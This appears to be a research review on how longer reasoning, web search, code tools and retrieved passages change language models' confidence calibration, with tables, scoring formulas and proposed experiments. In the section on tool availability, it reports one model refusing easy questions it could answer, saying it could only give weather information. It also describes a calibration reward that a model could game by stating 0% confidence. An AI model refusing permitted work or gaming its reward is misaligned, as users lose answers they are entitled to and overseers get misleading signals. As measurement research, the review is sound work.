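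When testers add "Wait," to make a model reason for longer, the word itself could account for part of any change in confidence that they attribute to length. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, asked seven open models 21,500 multiple-choice questions and looked for phrases in the reasoning that went with high or low confidence. In a small DeepSeek model, phrases built around "options hmm" and "answer wait let" went with higher confidence, and "really stuck" went with lower confidence.

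The evidence that these phrases cause the change is weaker. When Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, ECE fell for six of the seven models and stayed the same for the other. If the phrases were responsible, telling the models to use them should have raised ECE, but it fell for five of the seven. Some of the change probably came from giving the models any extra instruction. One model's accuracy rose from 27% to 50% when it had to avoid the phrases, so the instruction affected more than its choice of words.

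The same study found no consistent link between the length of a model's reasoning and its confidence. For most models the estimated effect was close to zero, and its direction varied. This seems to contradict the view that reasoning makes models more confident, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

The researchers didn't assign the reasoning lengths. If difficult questions lead to both longer reasoning and lower confidence, while reasoning itself raises confidence, the two effects could cancel out.

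The other explanation is that confidence had little room to vary. Ozaki and colleagues mainly measured it by adding "So, the answer is" to the finished reasoning and reading the probability of the option the model chose. By then the reasoning has usually named an option, and the model will almost always repeat it. For an overconfident model, accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence, which is between 93% and 99% for the five reasoning models. Reasoning length can hardly affect confidence that is nearly always close to 100%. The researchers got a similar result when the models stated their confidence as text, so the measurement method may not fully explain the finding.

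### Using the extra tokens to look for mistakes

A model can also use extra reasoning to assess its confidence instead of to improve its answer. Mei and colleagues gave a model the reasoning from an earlier attempt and asked how likely the answer was to be right, without letting it change the answer. In one case, a model had to say what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from the two men's biographies, with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When it checked this reasoning for flaws, it found that it had relied on rough guesses about dates and reduced its confidence to 20%.

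The instruction made a large difference. The researchers compared a neutral request to review the reasoning, a request to find its flaws, and the same request with the original confidence hidden. Here is what happened on a chemistry question that both models had answered incorrectly:

| Model | Original confidence | Neutral review | Find the flaws | Find the flaws, original confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
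| o3-mini | 95% | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Averaged over the models, a neutral review slightly increased expected calibration error (ECE), while looking for flaws reduced it, especially on SimpleQA. But the improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

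Even the models that improved may not have found real mistakes. Asking a model to criticize an answer will probably lower its confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. For an overconfident model, that reduces ECE even if the criticism is worthless, and subtracting 15 points from every confidence score might have reduced it as much. On StrategyQA, where the models were already accurate, the version that hid the original confidence made ECE slightly worse. AUROC would show whether confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones, but Mei and colleagues don't report it.

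A token limit therefore doesn't fully describe the reasoning a model may do. Two tests could allow the same number of tokens and get quite different confidences because only one prompts the model for criticism.

### How the results fit together

The table sorts the findings by who set the length, whether accuracy improved, and what the researchers measured.

| Study and task | Who set the length | Accuracy | Effect of more reasoning on confidence |
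|---|---|---|---|
| Podolak and Verma, mathematics | tester | rose a lot | better AUROC |
| Podolak and Verma, facts | tester | barely rose | better AUROC |
| Mei and colleagues, science | tester set the effort or budget | rose | better ECE |
| Mei and colleagues, facts | tester set the effort or budget | barely rose | worse ECE |
| Tao and colleagues, facts | tester set the effort | direction not given in the text | better numerical and worded confidence |
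| Lacombe and colleagues, expert labels | tester set the budget | rose, then fell | more overstatement of the evidence |
| Ozaki and colleagues, multiple choice | model | not compared by length | no consistent change |

When reasoning made models more accurate, their confidence also became more reliable on whichever score the researchers used. If accuracy barely changed, the result depended on the score and the model. Only Podolak and Verma both set the reasoning length and measured how well confidence ranks the answers. The claim that reasoning improves this ranking is plausible, but it rests mainly on one model and 270 questions and needs to be replicated.

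Higher accuracy alone could explain an improvement in ECE, as it could on Humanity's Last Exam. Mei and colleagues found that ECE was generally lower on sets of questions where accuracy was higher.

All the models in these six studies came out in 2025 or earlier. Developers have since changed how models reason and how much they reason by default, so the gains and losses may not carry over to current models.

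### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would give current models the same questions at several assigned levels of reasoning effort, including no reasoning where a model allows it. Some questions would be ones a model can work out, and others ones it can only remember. With 270 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too wide to detect many of the effects described here. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points. The tester would report accuracy, average confidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC at every level to show which of them change.

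The most useful addition would be to separate the answer from the confidence. The tester would take the answer a model gives at low effort and ask for its confidence twice, in separate sessions: once straight away, and once after long reasoning about whether that answer is right. Any change would then have to come from the model's judgment of the answer, because the answer stays the same. The explanations above predict different results:

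| Explanation | Prediction when the answer is fixed |
|---|---|
| Reasoning helps only by making answers more accurate | AUROC stays about the same |
| Reasoning brings up alternatives, as Podolak and Verma suggest | AUROC rises, even on factual questions |
| Reasoning defends an early choice, as Hiremath and Hiremath suggest | Confidence in wrong answers rises |

Longer reasoning could raise a model's confidence in whatever answer it chose and still help it separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, confidence might rise by 5 points in wrong answers and by 15 in right ones. Testers should therefore publish the average confidence in right and wrong answers separately, along with the scores.

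Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length in some runs would also help, because Kim and Kang found that preceding text affects token probabilities. If irrelevant text changed stated confidence as much as real reasoning did, the reasoning would be giving the model little information about whether its answer was right. Other runs could lengthen the reasoning with words other than "Wait," to check whether that word has its own effect.

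The main part of this experiment would need 40,000 answers per model, with five answers to each of 2,000 questions at each of four effort levels. A smaller version, with one answer per question at each of two effort levels, would need 4,000. That would be enough to show whether a model's calibration depends strongly on effort, and so whether a test that reports only one level omits information its readers need.

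## How web search and code execution change confidence

Longer reasoning draws only on what a model already knows, while search and code add new text that the model has to decide how far to trust. In the most direct comparison so far, a small model became more confident in its wrong answers when it could search and less confident when it could run code. The tools also changed how often the model was right, so this result may not mean that search harms calibration and code improves it. Whether a search finds the answer seems to matter more than whether the model searched.

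### Confidence in wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in three ways. With direct prompting, the model answered without tools, while with prompted tool use it could also call one. For trained tool use, the researchers first used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to use the tool over several steps. The tool was search for two sets of factual questions and a Python interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems.

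They measured confidence only on questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions, so that each average covers the same questions.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: direct | prompted | trained | Confidence in wrong answers: direct | prompted | trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
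| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Confidence in wrong answers rose at each step with search and fell at each step with code. Both changes were statistically significant between direct prompting and trained tool use. When the researchers prompted the model to use code without training it to, its accuracy also fell by 15 points on MATH-500 and by almost two-thirds on the AIME problems.

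Xuan and colleagues think the difference comes from feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which gives the model a reason for doubt. A search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and the model may become more confident just because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A program can also run without errors and still give a wrong answer, like the one that rounded √867 too early and printed 107.

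### Taking accuracy into account

Calibration also depends on how often the model is right, which confidence in wrong answers doesn't measure. Subtracting accuracy from that confidence gives a rough estimate of overconfidence, assuming the model was about as confident in its correct answers. For the trained models, these estimates are within about 3 points of the expected calibration error (ECE) that Xuan and colleagues report elsewhere, so the assumption seems reasonable for those models.

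| Questions | Tool | Estimated overconfidence: direct | prompted | trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 72 points | 56 | 52 |
| HotpotQA | search | 67 points | 69 | 69 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 85 points | 87 | 69 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 81 points | 85 | 68 |
| MATH-500 | code | 34 points | 43 | 12 |

On Natural Questions, search reduced overconfidence by about 20 points, because accuracy rose much more than confidence did. Prompted code increased overconfidence on all three sets of problems, because accuracy fell more than confidence did. Only trained code clearly helped on every set.

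The original measure still matters to someone who receives a wrong answer, since 95% confidence is more misleading than 88%. But it doesn't support the claim that search worsens calibration overall.

There are other reasons to doubt a general difference between the two tools. The tests used different questions for search and code, and confidence on the mathematics questions started at about 97%, so it could hardly rise. The questions the model still got wrong with search probably include many for which the search returned misleading text. The trained condition also changed the model, so part of the effect could come from the training. A tester could check this by switching the tool off in the trained model. A model with 3 billion parameters may also handle tools quite differently from a current commercial one.

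### Training search agents to be calibrated

Xuan and colleagues then added confidence to the training reward. One version gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score. The model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0, the same as a right answer with 0% confidence (1 − 1 = 0). With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy roughly halved, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

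The researchers' preferred reward keeps right and wrong answers apart. If c is the confidence and b₁ and b₂ are positive constants:

Reward for a right answer = 1 + b₁ × (1 − (1 − c)²)

Reward for a wrong answer = −b₂ × c²

A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. If they differ, it gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence that is too high or too low.

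This version cut ECE on Natural Questions to 0.303 and raised accuracy slightly to 45.5%. The largest reduction in ECE was 68%, from 0.610 to 0.192, on SimpleQA Verified, a checked set of 1,000 factual questions that the researchers hadn't used for training. AUROC rose for all three models on all three sets of factual questions, so the training did more than lower every confidence by the same amount. For the model with code, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024.

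A better search tool achieved about as much as this training. The 3-billion-parameter search agent, without calibration training, answered SimpleQA Verified using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then using live web search. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2%, perhaps partly because some web pages list the benchmark's answers, and its ECE fell from 0.610 to about 0.21. These figures imply that its average confidence barely changed, from about 96% with the old Wikipedia to about 97% with the web, although its accuracy more than doubled.

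### What unhelpful passages do

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four small open models three passages from an ordinary retriever, and each model had an average ECE above 0.4. To find out why, they gave two of the models a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

| Added to the correct passage | Average confidence | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
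|---|---|---|---|
| Two irrelevant passages | rose | down 8.6% | down 15.7% |
| Two passages on the topic, without the answer | rose | down 4.6% | down 10.7% |
| Two passages supporting a wrong answer | about the same | down 9.1% | down 16.1% |

Irrelevant passages contain no evidence about the answer, yet they raised the models' confidence. Passages that contradict the correct one should usually lower confidence, but the models picked an answer and stayed about as confident as before. ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other.

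Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples in which the models judged retrieved passages before answering. This improved expected calibration error (ECE) by 10.9% on familiar kinds of question and 8.0% on others. One of their rules tells a model to fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. That may work for older facts, but a model asked about last week's election would do better to compare the sources.

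In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of helpful and unhelpful passages. They used Llama for English questions and Qwen for Chinese ones. The table gives Brier scores for confidence measured as a stated number and as agreement among 16 answers.

| Passages | English, stated | English, agreement | Chinese, stated | Chinese, agreement |
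|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.441 | 0.261 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.208 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.075 |

Including one helpful passage among ten greatly improved the agreement scores, and adding ten more unhelpful passages barely changed them. On the English questions, providing only unhelpful passages made the agreement score worse but the stated score much better.

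The better score may be misleading, because these figures leave out questions the model refused to answer. Qwen2.5-7B refused 2.7% of questions without any passages, 36.3% with ten unhelpful ones, and none when one of the ten was helpful. With only unhelpful passages, it refused more than a third of the questions it could have answered from memory. On Zhou and colleagues' overall Brier score, which accounts for refusals, unhelpful passages worsened the result from 0.245 to 0.325, while one helpful passage improved it to 0.079. A test of search therefore needs a rule for scoring refusals, or the tool may seem to improve calibration only by changing which questions the model answers.

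### Searching for answers that don't exist

Web search can't settle some questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these are about the future, some rest on a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others are ambiguous, such as a question about the capital of Georgia that doesn't specify whether it means the country or the US state. The right response is to abstain by expressing uncertainty, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

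Averaged over nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 3.7 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

As o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, was allowed more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling up to the highest limit tested, 19. Tests that allow one search could therefore give a different impression of how well the same model recognises unanswerable questions than tests that allow twenty.

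The content of the search results made a much larger difference. The models abstained about 90% to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, and less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. This doesn't prove that the documents caused the difference, since questions with well-documented problems may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten documents per question indicating that it had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the searches often failed to return them. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised it by 10 points.

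Xie and colleagues measured abstention, not confidence, so a model that answered "Atlanta" with 50% confidence would count as failing to abstain. But their results reveal a risk that doesn't appear in tests with only answerable questions.

### Evidence in favour of search

Lacombe and colleagues asked models to supply the confidence label that climate scientists had given to a statement. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. It also reduced the models' tendency to overstate the evidence. On a scale from 0 to 3, Flash's average label was 0.27 above the experts' without search and 0.10 above with it.

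However, each statement is a sentence from an IPCC report, which prints the label in brackets after it, so a search for the sentence could return the label. To find out whether the models were weighing evidence or copying labels, a tester would have to block the reports and any pages that quote them. As with the reasoning results, this test concerns the experts' confidence in a statement, not the model's confidence in its own answer.

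*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that an agent's own confidence can be useful after a long search. It tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp's hard web questions. Both were badly overconfident. Even the better of the two got only 53% of its answers right when it gave 90% to 94% confidence. But answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and answers above 95% were right more than twice as often as answers overall.

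The researchers had an agent start over, up to ten times, whenever its confidence was below a threshold they had chosen on a separate set of questions.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b: accuracy | average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: accuracy | average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Most common of ten answers | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Retry when confidence is low | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |

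Retrying only when confidence was low beat a vote among ten answers for both models, with far fewer attempts.

Ou and colleagues didn't ask for confidence without search, so we don't know whether search made the ranking better or worse. Their prompt also told the agents to "assume all questions can be answered" and never to report that they couldn't find an answer. These instructions suit BrowseComp, where every question has an answer, but they may inflate confidence. They would also be bad instructions for questions like the one about tigers' eggs.

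### Forecasts with and without search

Lee and colleagues make a cleaner comparison in *TimeSeek*, because each model forecast the same events with and without search. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave probabilities for 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life. The researchers compared them with the market price:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market price's Brier score)

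A score of 0 means the model did as well as the price, and a negative score means it did worse. Over all the forecasts, search improved every model's score, by between 0.14 and 0.59. The effect varied greatly by subject:

| Category | Average change with search | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Sports | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Financial markets | +0.07 | 5 of 10 |
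| Science and technology | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Politics | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |

On politics questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but did much worse with search (−0.484). Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages contain more of the useful information on some subjects than on others.

The averages for politics and for science and technology are too close to zero to show that search generally hurts there. Each category has only 30 markets, and the study gives no margins of error. The skill score also magnifies changes where the market is accurate. Improving a model's Brier score from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 1 to its skill if the market price has a Brier score of 0.05, but only 0.25 if the price has a Brier score of 0.20. This may partly explain why search helped much more just before a market closed (by 1.18 on average) than just after it opened (0.06), although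 late searches can also find more recent news.

These results don't show whether search changed calibration or the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, because the Brier score combines the two.

Claude's skill score was highest, at 0.109, when it ran four to seven searches, compared with −0.811 for one to three searches and −0.115 for 13 or more. Claude chose how often to search, so the number of searches may reflect how hard the question was, just as reasoning length may when the model chooses it. These scores therefore don't show that a limit of seven searches would be best.

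### Having a tool and using it

A tool can affect answers even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked six models each question without a tool, and then with a tool from the same field that couldn't answer it, such as one that looks up current astronomical data.

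Overall accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could name an anemometer without tools, but when given a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The four models below differ in how their accuracy and tool use changed.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool available | Share of questions on which it called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
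| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

The tool seems to have signaled to Flash-Lite which topics were in scope. A general web search tool is less likely to have this effect, because it doesn't suggest a narrow range of topics. Adding one sentence of instructions raised Flash-Lite's accuracy with the tool to 64.4%. Paturi and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but their results show that testers can't assume an unused tool has no effect.

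A model may search mostly when it is unsure, which also complicates comparisons between its answers with and without search. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reduces this selection effect by first measuring how often a model solves each problem without tools, over as many as 1,024 attempts. Models still called tools on problems they solved without them more than 90% of the time, and did worse when they called them. Selection may still explain part of that drop, because a model might call tools when an attempt is already going badly.

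Medical trials usually compare everyone offered a treatment with everyone not offered it. Researchers then sometimes divide the difference by the share who took the treatment to estimate its effect on them. This calculation can fail for tools. Flash-Lite's accuracy fell by 76 points although it called the tool on only 7.8% of questions, so the division gives an impossible drop of 974 points on the questions where it called the tool. The method assumes that offering the tool has no effect unless the model calls it, but here the offer clearly lowered accuracy even on questions where the model made no call.

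### Tests on more recent models

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. Each model answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times per question, using Python and file-search tools. In one condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many more.

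Burying the documents lowered every model's accuracy, by 4 points (GPT-5.6-sol) to 18 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro), even though the models made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls. Strong models therefore still have trouble finding the right text. However, the test is small, and Sánchez found that some of its conclusions depend on how the grading program matches answers.

Sánchez also reports that the models stated about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Users therefore couldn't rely on the stated confidence to decide which answers to check, although they could with Ou and colleagues' agents.

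Models had to answer once they used up their search budget. This happened on 55% of Claude Fable 5's questions with buried documents, and it got 72% of those right, compared with 87% of the ones it answered freely. GPT-5.6-sol got 44% of its forced answers right and 88% of its free ones. The forced questions were probably harder, but whatever the reason for the lower accuracy, a calibrated model should be less confident when it runs out of budget.

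### How to isolate the effect of each tool

None of these studies measures confidence on the same questions with search, with code, and with neither. A tester could do this with questions that need both facts and a calculation, such as how many days passed between the births of Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace. Search can supply the dates, code can count the days, and a strong model may be able to do both without tools. The same model, with the same reasoning effort, would answer every question in four settings: no tools, search only, code only, and both.

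A few extra conditions would help to explain any differences:

| Change to the setting | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| List the tool but forbid the model to call it | no tool | the effect of having the tool without using it |
| Make search return irrelevant pages of the same length | real search | the effect of what the pages contain |
| Put the pages from an earlier search straight into the prompt | the search that found them | the effect of having done the search |
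| Replace error messages from code with a neutral message | ordinary code execution | whether errors reduce overconfidence, as Xuan and colleagues suggest |

The test should include some questions that have no answer, because search may affect confidence differently on them. The tester would report the same scores as in the proposed experiment on reasoning length. With 2,000 questions, the four main settings would require 8,000 answers per model, and each extra condition would add 2,000.

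## Can calibration scores from different settings be compared?

A lower calibration error with web search or a larger reasoning budget doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at judging its own answers. Extra computation usually raises accuracy, and when a model is overconfident, higher accuracy lowers its calibration error even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The Brier score and AUROC have related problems, but a carefully designed comparison avoids most of them.

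### A model that always says 90%

A model that gives every answer 90% confidence might get 40% of its answers right with short reasoning and 70% with longer reasoning. Its ECE would fall from 50 points to 20, and its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.25. Its AUROC would be 0.5 both times, because right and wrong answers all get the same confidence.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give formulas for any model that has accuracy a and always states confidence q:

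ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

If a model's confidence stays at 90%, each 10-point gain in accuracy lowers its Brier score by 0.08. Each gain also lowers its ECE by 10 points until accuracy reaches 90%.

The same thing happens to a model with some ability to spot its mistakes. Suppose another model always states its confidence as either 100% or 50%. However long it reasons, it gives 100% to nine out of ten of its right answers and six out of ten of its wrong ones.

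| | Always 90%: 40% right | Always 90%: 70% right | 100% or 50%: 40% right | 100% or 50%: 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The lower ECE helps users, because the stated confidence is now less misleading to anyone who takes it literally. But neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones any better than before.

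### Comparing models with random numbers

In April 2025, Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's new reasoning models had much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than earlier models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the lower errors reflected better confidence estimates. They kept each model's answers but replaced its confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100.

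| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

o3 had by far the lowest error, but it was not significantly better than random numbers, and the other three models were much worse than random. o3 had spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole scale, which lowered its average. Han and colleagues point out that on a test where most answers are wrong, simply stating lower confidence reduces the error. When they plotted o3's accuracy at each level of confidence, they saw no strong relationship between the two.

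The random numbers' error was also nine points lower with o3's answers than with o1's. The numbers contain no information about either model, so this difference must come from the answers.

The researchers then tested all four models on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, and each got more than 96% right. o1 stated about 100% confidence and had a calibration error of 4, compared with 83 on the exam. Its average confidence differed by seven points between the two tests, so nearly all the change in its calibration error came from accuracy.

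On GSM8K, o3 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence score, o3 gave no explanation but stopped stating confidence below 50%. Its calibration error fell to 9, while its accuracy hardly changed. Testers comparing two settings therefore need to ask for confidence in the same words in both, because a small change in wording can affect calibration more than the tool or budget under study.

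### How closely calibration error follows accuracy

Mei and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across five sets of questions for each of four reasoning models. It was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their explanation is that an overconfident model states high confidence whatever the question, so its ECE falls as its accuracy rises. They take Claude's weaker correlation as a sign of better calibration.

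Each correlation uses only five data points, one per set of questions. It measures how close they are to a straight line, not how steep the line is. A model whose ECE moved only between 4 and 6 points could have a correlation of −1 and still be well calibrated on all five sets. The correlations for the other three models show a strong link with accuracy, but Claude's lower figure is weak evidence that its confidence better matches its ability.

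Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared models on the same questions and found that larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger drops in expected calibration error (ECE). Across 40 comparisons, each between a stronger and a weaker model or between two reasoning modes of one model, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45).

### Murphy's three terms

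To see what has changed between two settings, a tester can split the Brier score into the three terms used earlier for models A and B. The meteorologist Allan Murphy introduced this split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The tester groups answers that received the same confidence and calculates:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- **Calibration** = sum over groups of (share of answers) × (confidence − accuracy in the group)²
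- **Resolution** = sum over groups of (share of answers) × (accuracy in the group − overall accuracy)²
- **Uncertainty** = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

Resolution measures how well confidence separates likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty is the Brier score a model would get if its confidence in every answer equaled its overall accuracy.

| | Always 90%: 40% right | Always 90%: 70% right | 100% or 50%: 40% right | 100% or 50%: 70% right |
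|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.216 | 0.043 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Resolution hardly changes for either model, so the whole improvement comes from the other two terms.

In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term is the same for every forecaster because forecasts don't affect how often it rains. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes the term as a property of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecasts. But a language model predicts whether its own answers are right, and a larger budget changes those answers, so it can change all three terms.

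Comparing Brier scores across settings can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model always gives its true overall accuracy as its confidence in each answer, and search raises that accuracy from 20% to 50%. Its Brier score gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.25, although it makes fewer mistakes and is perfectly calibrated in both settings. The score worsens because uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy, where a constant confidence is least useful for predicting whether an answer is right.

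To allow for this, a tester can divide the Brier score by the uncertainty term and subtract the result from 1. A score above zero means the model's confidence is better than a constant confidence. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the same standard for a useful forecast: resolution should exceed the calibration term. None of the four columns in the table meets this standard.

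*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction, so a model that gave 0% confidence to all its right answers and 100% to all its wrong ones would have the highest possible resolution. Its AUROC would be zero, which is one reason to report both measures.

### Adjusting for accuracy

If accuracy distorts the comparison, a tester could try to hold it constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues proposed three ways to do this and tested them on pairs of open models and on single models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 45.3% to 60.3%.

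| Method | ECE without thinking | ECE with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Reweight answers so that both modes have the same accuracy | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Keep only questions that both modes got right or both got wrong | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| Have both modes judge the same answers | 40.3 | 32.5 |

Without any adjustment, thinking seems to improve calibration a lot, but under two of the adjustment methods it makes calibration slightly worse. Across all the experiments, an adjustment changed which model or mode scored better in 265 of 720 comparisons. For 122 of those, the change also occurred in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions.

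Yang, Zhang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default. For the thinking mode here, reweighting counts each right answer as about 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as about 1.38, which lowers accuracy to 45.3%. For the model whose confidence is always 90%, it restores the ECE from 20 points to the original 50.

But reweighting penalizes an accurate model that is already calibrated. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% confidence, while another is right 40% of the time and always gives 40%. Both have an ECE of zero. Reweighting the first model's results to 40% accuracy leaves its confidence at 70%, so it appears 30 points overconfident even though its confidence matched its original accuracy. The adjustment may therefore have produced some of the 265 reversals.

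The method assumes that a model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones would stay the same if its accuracy changed. This holds for a model that always reports 90% confidence, but not for one whose confidence varies with the question.

Keeping only questions with the same outcome has a different drawback in comparisons between budgets, because it excludes every question that the extra computation turned from wrong to right. Users would most like to know how confidence changed on those questions.

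Having both modes judge the same answers avoids these problems. Each mode rates its own answer and the other mode's answer to every question, so the share of right answers is the same for both and the tester keeps all the questions. On TriviaQA, the thinking mode was still ahead by 8 points under this method, which suggests that thinking improved the model's judgment as well as its answers. The method is limited because judging a given answer isn't quite the same task as stating confidence in one's own.

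### Methods that use different numbers of tokens

Comparing ways of measuring confidence can be unfair even when the model and questions are the same. Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers disagree. Semantic entropy looked far better at first, but it used about 14 times as many tokens. They then let the model reason for about 200 tokens before it stated its confidence.

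| Questions | Measure | Stated at once (about 15 tokens) | Stated after reasoning (about 220 tokens) | Semantic entropy (about 220 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | AUROC | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| | Accuracy | 39% | 55% | 37% |
| Facts | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| | Accuracy | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| Mathematics | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| | Accuracy | 27% | 56% | 25% |

When stated confidence and semantic entropy used the same number of tokens, the overall gap in AUROC between them halved, from 0.32 to 0.16. On factual questions the remaining gap was 0.05, which is within the margin of error. Podolak and Verma conclude that the reliability of a confidence score depends on computation, not the choice of method. Their factual results fit this well, but on mathematics a gap of 0.13 remained, and stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close to semantic entropy.

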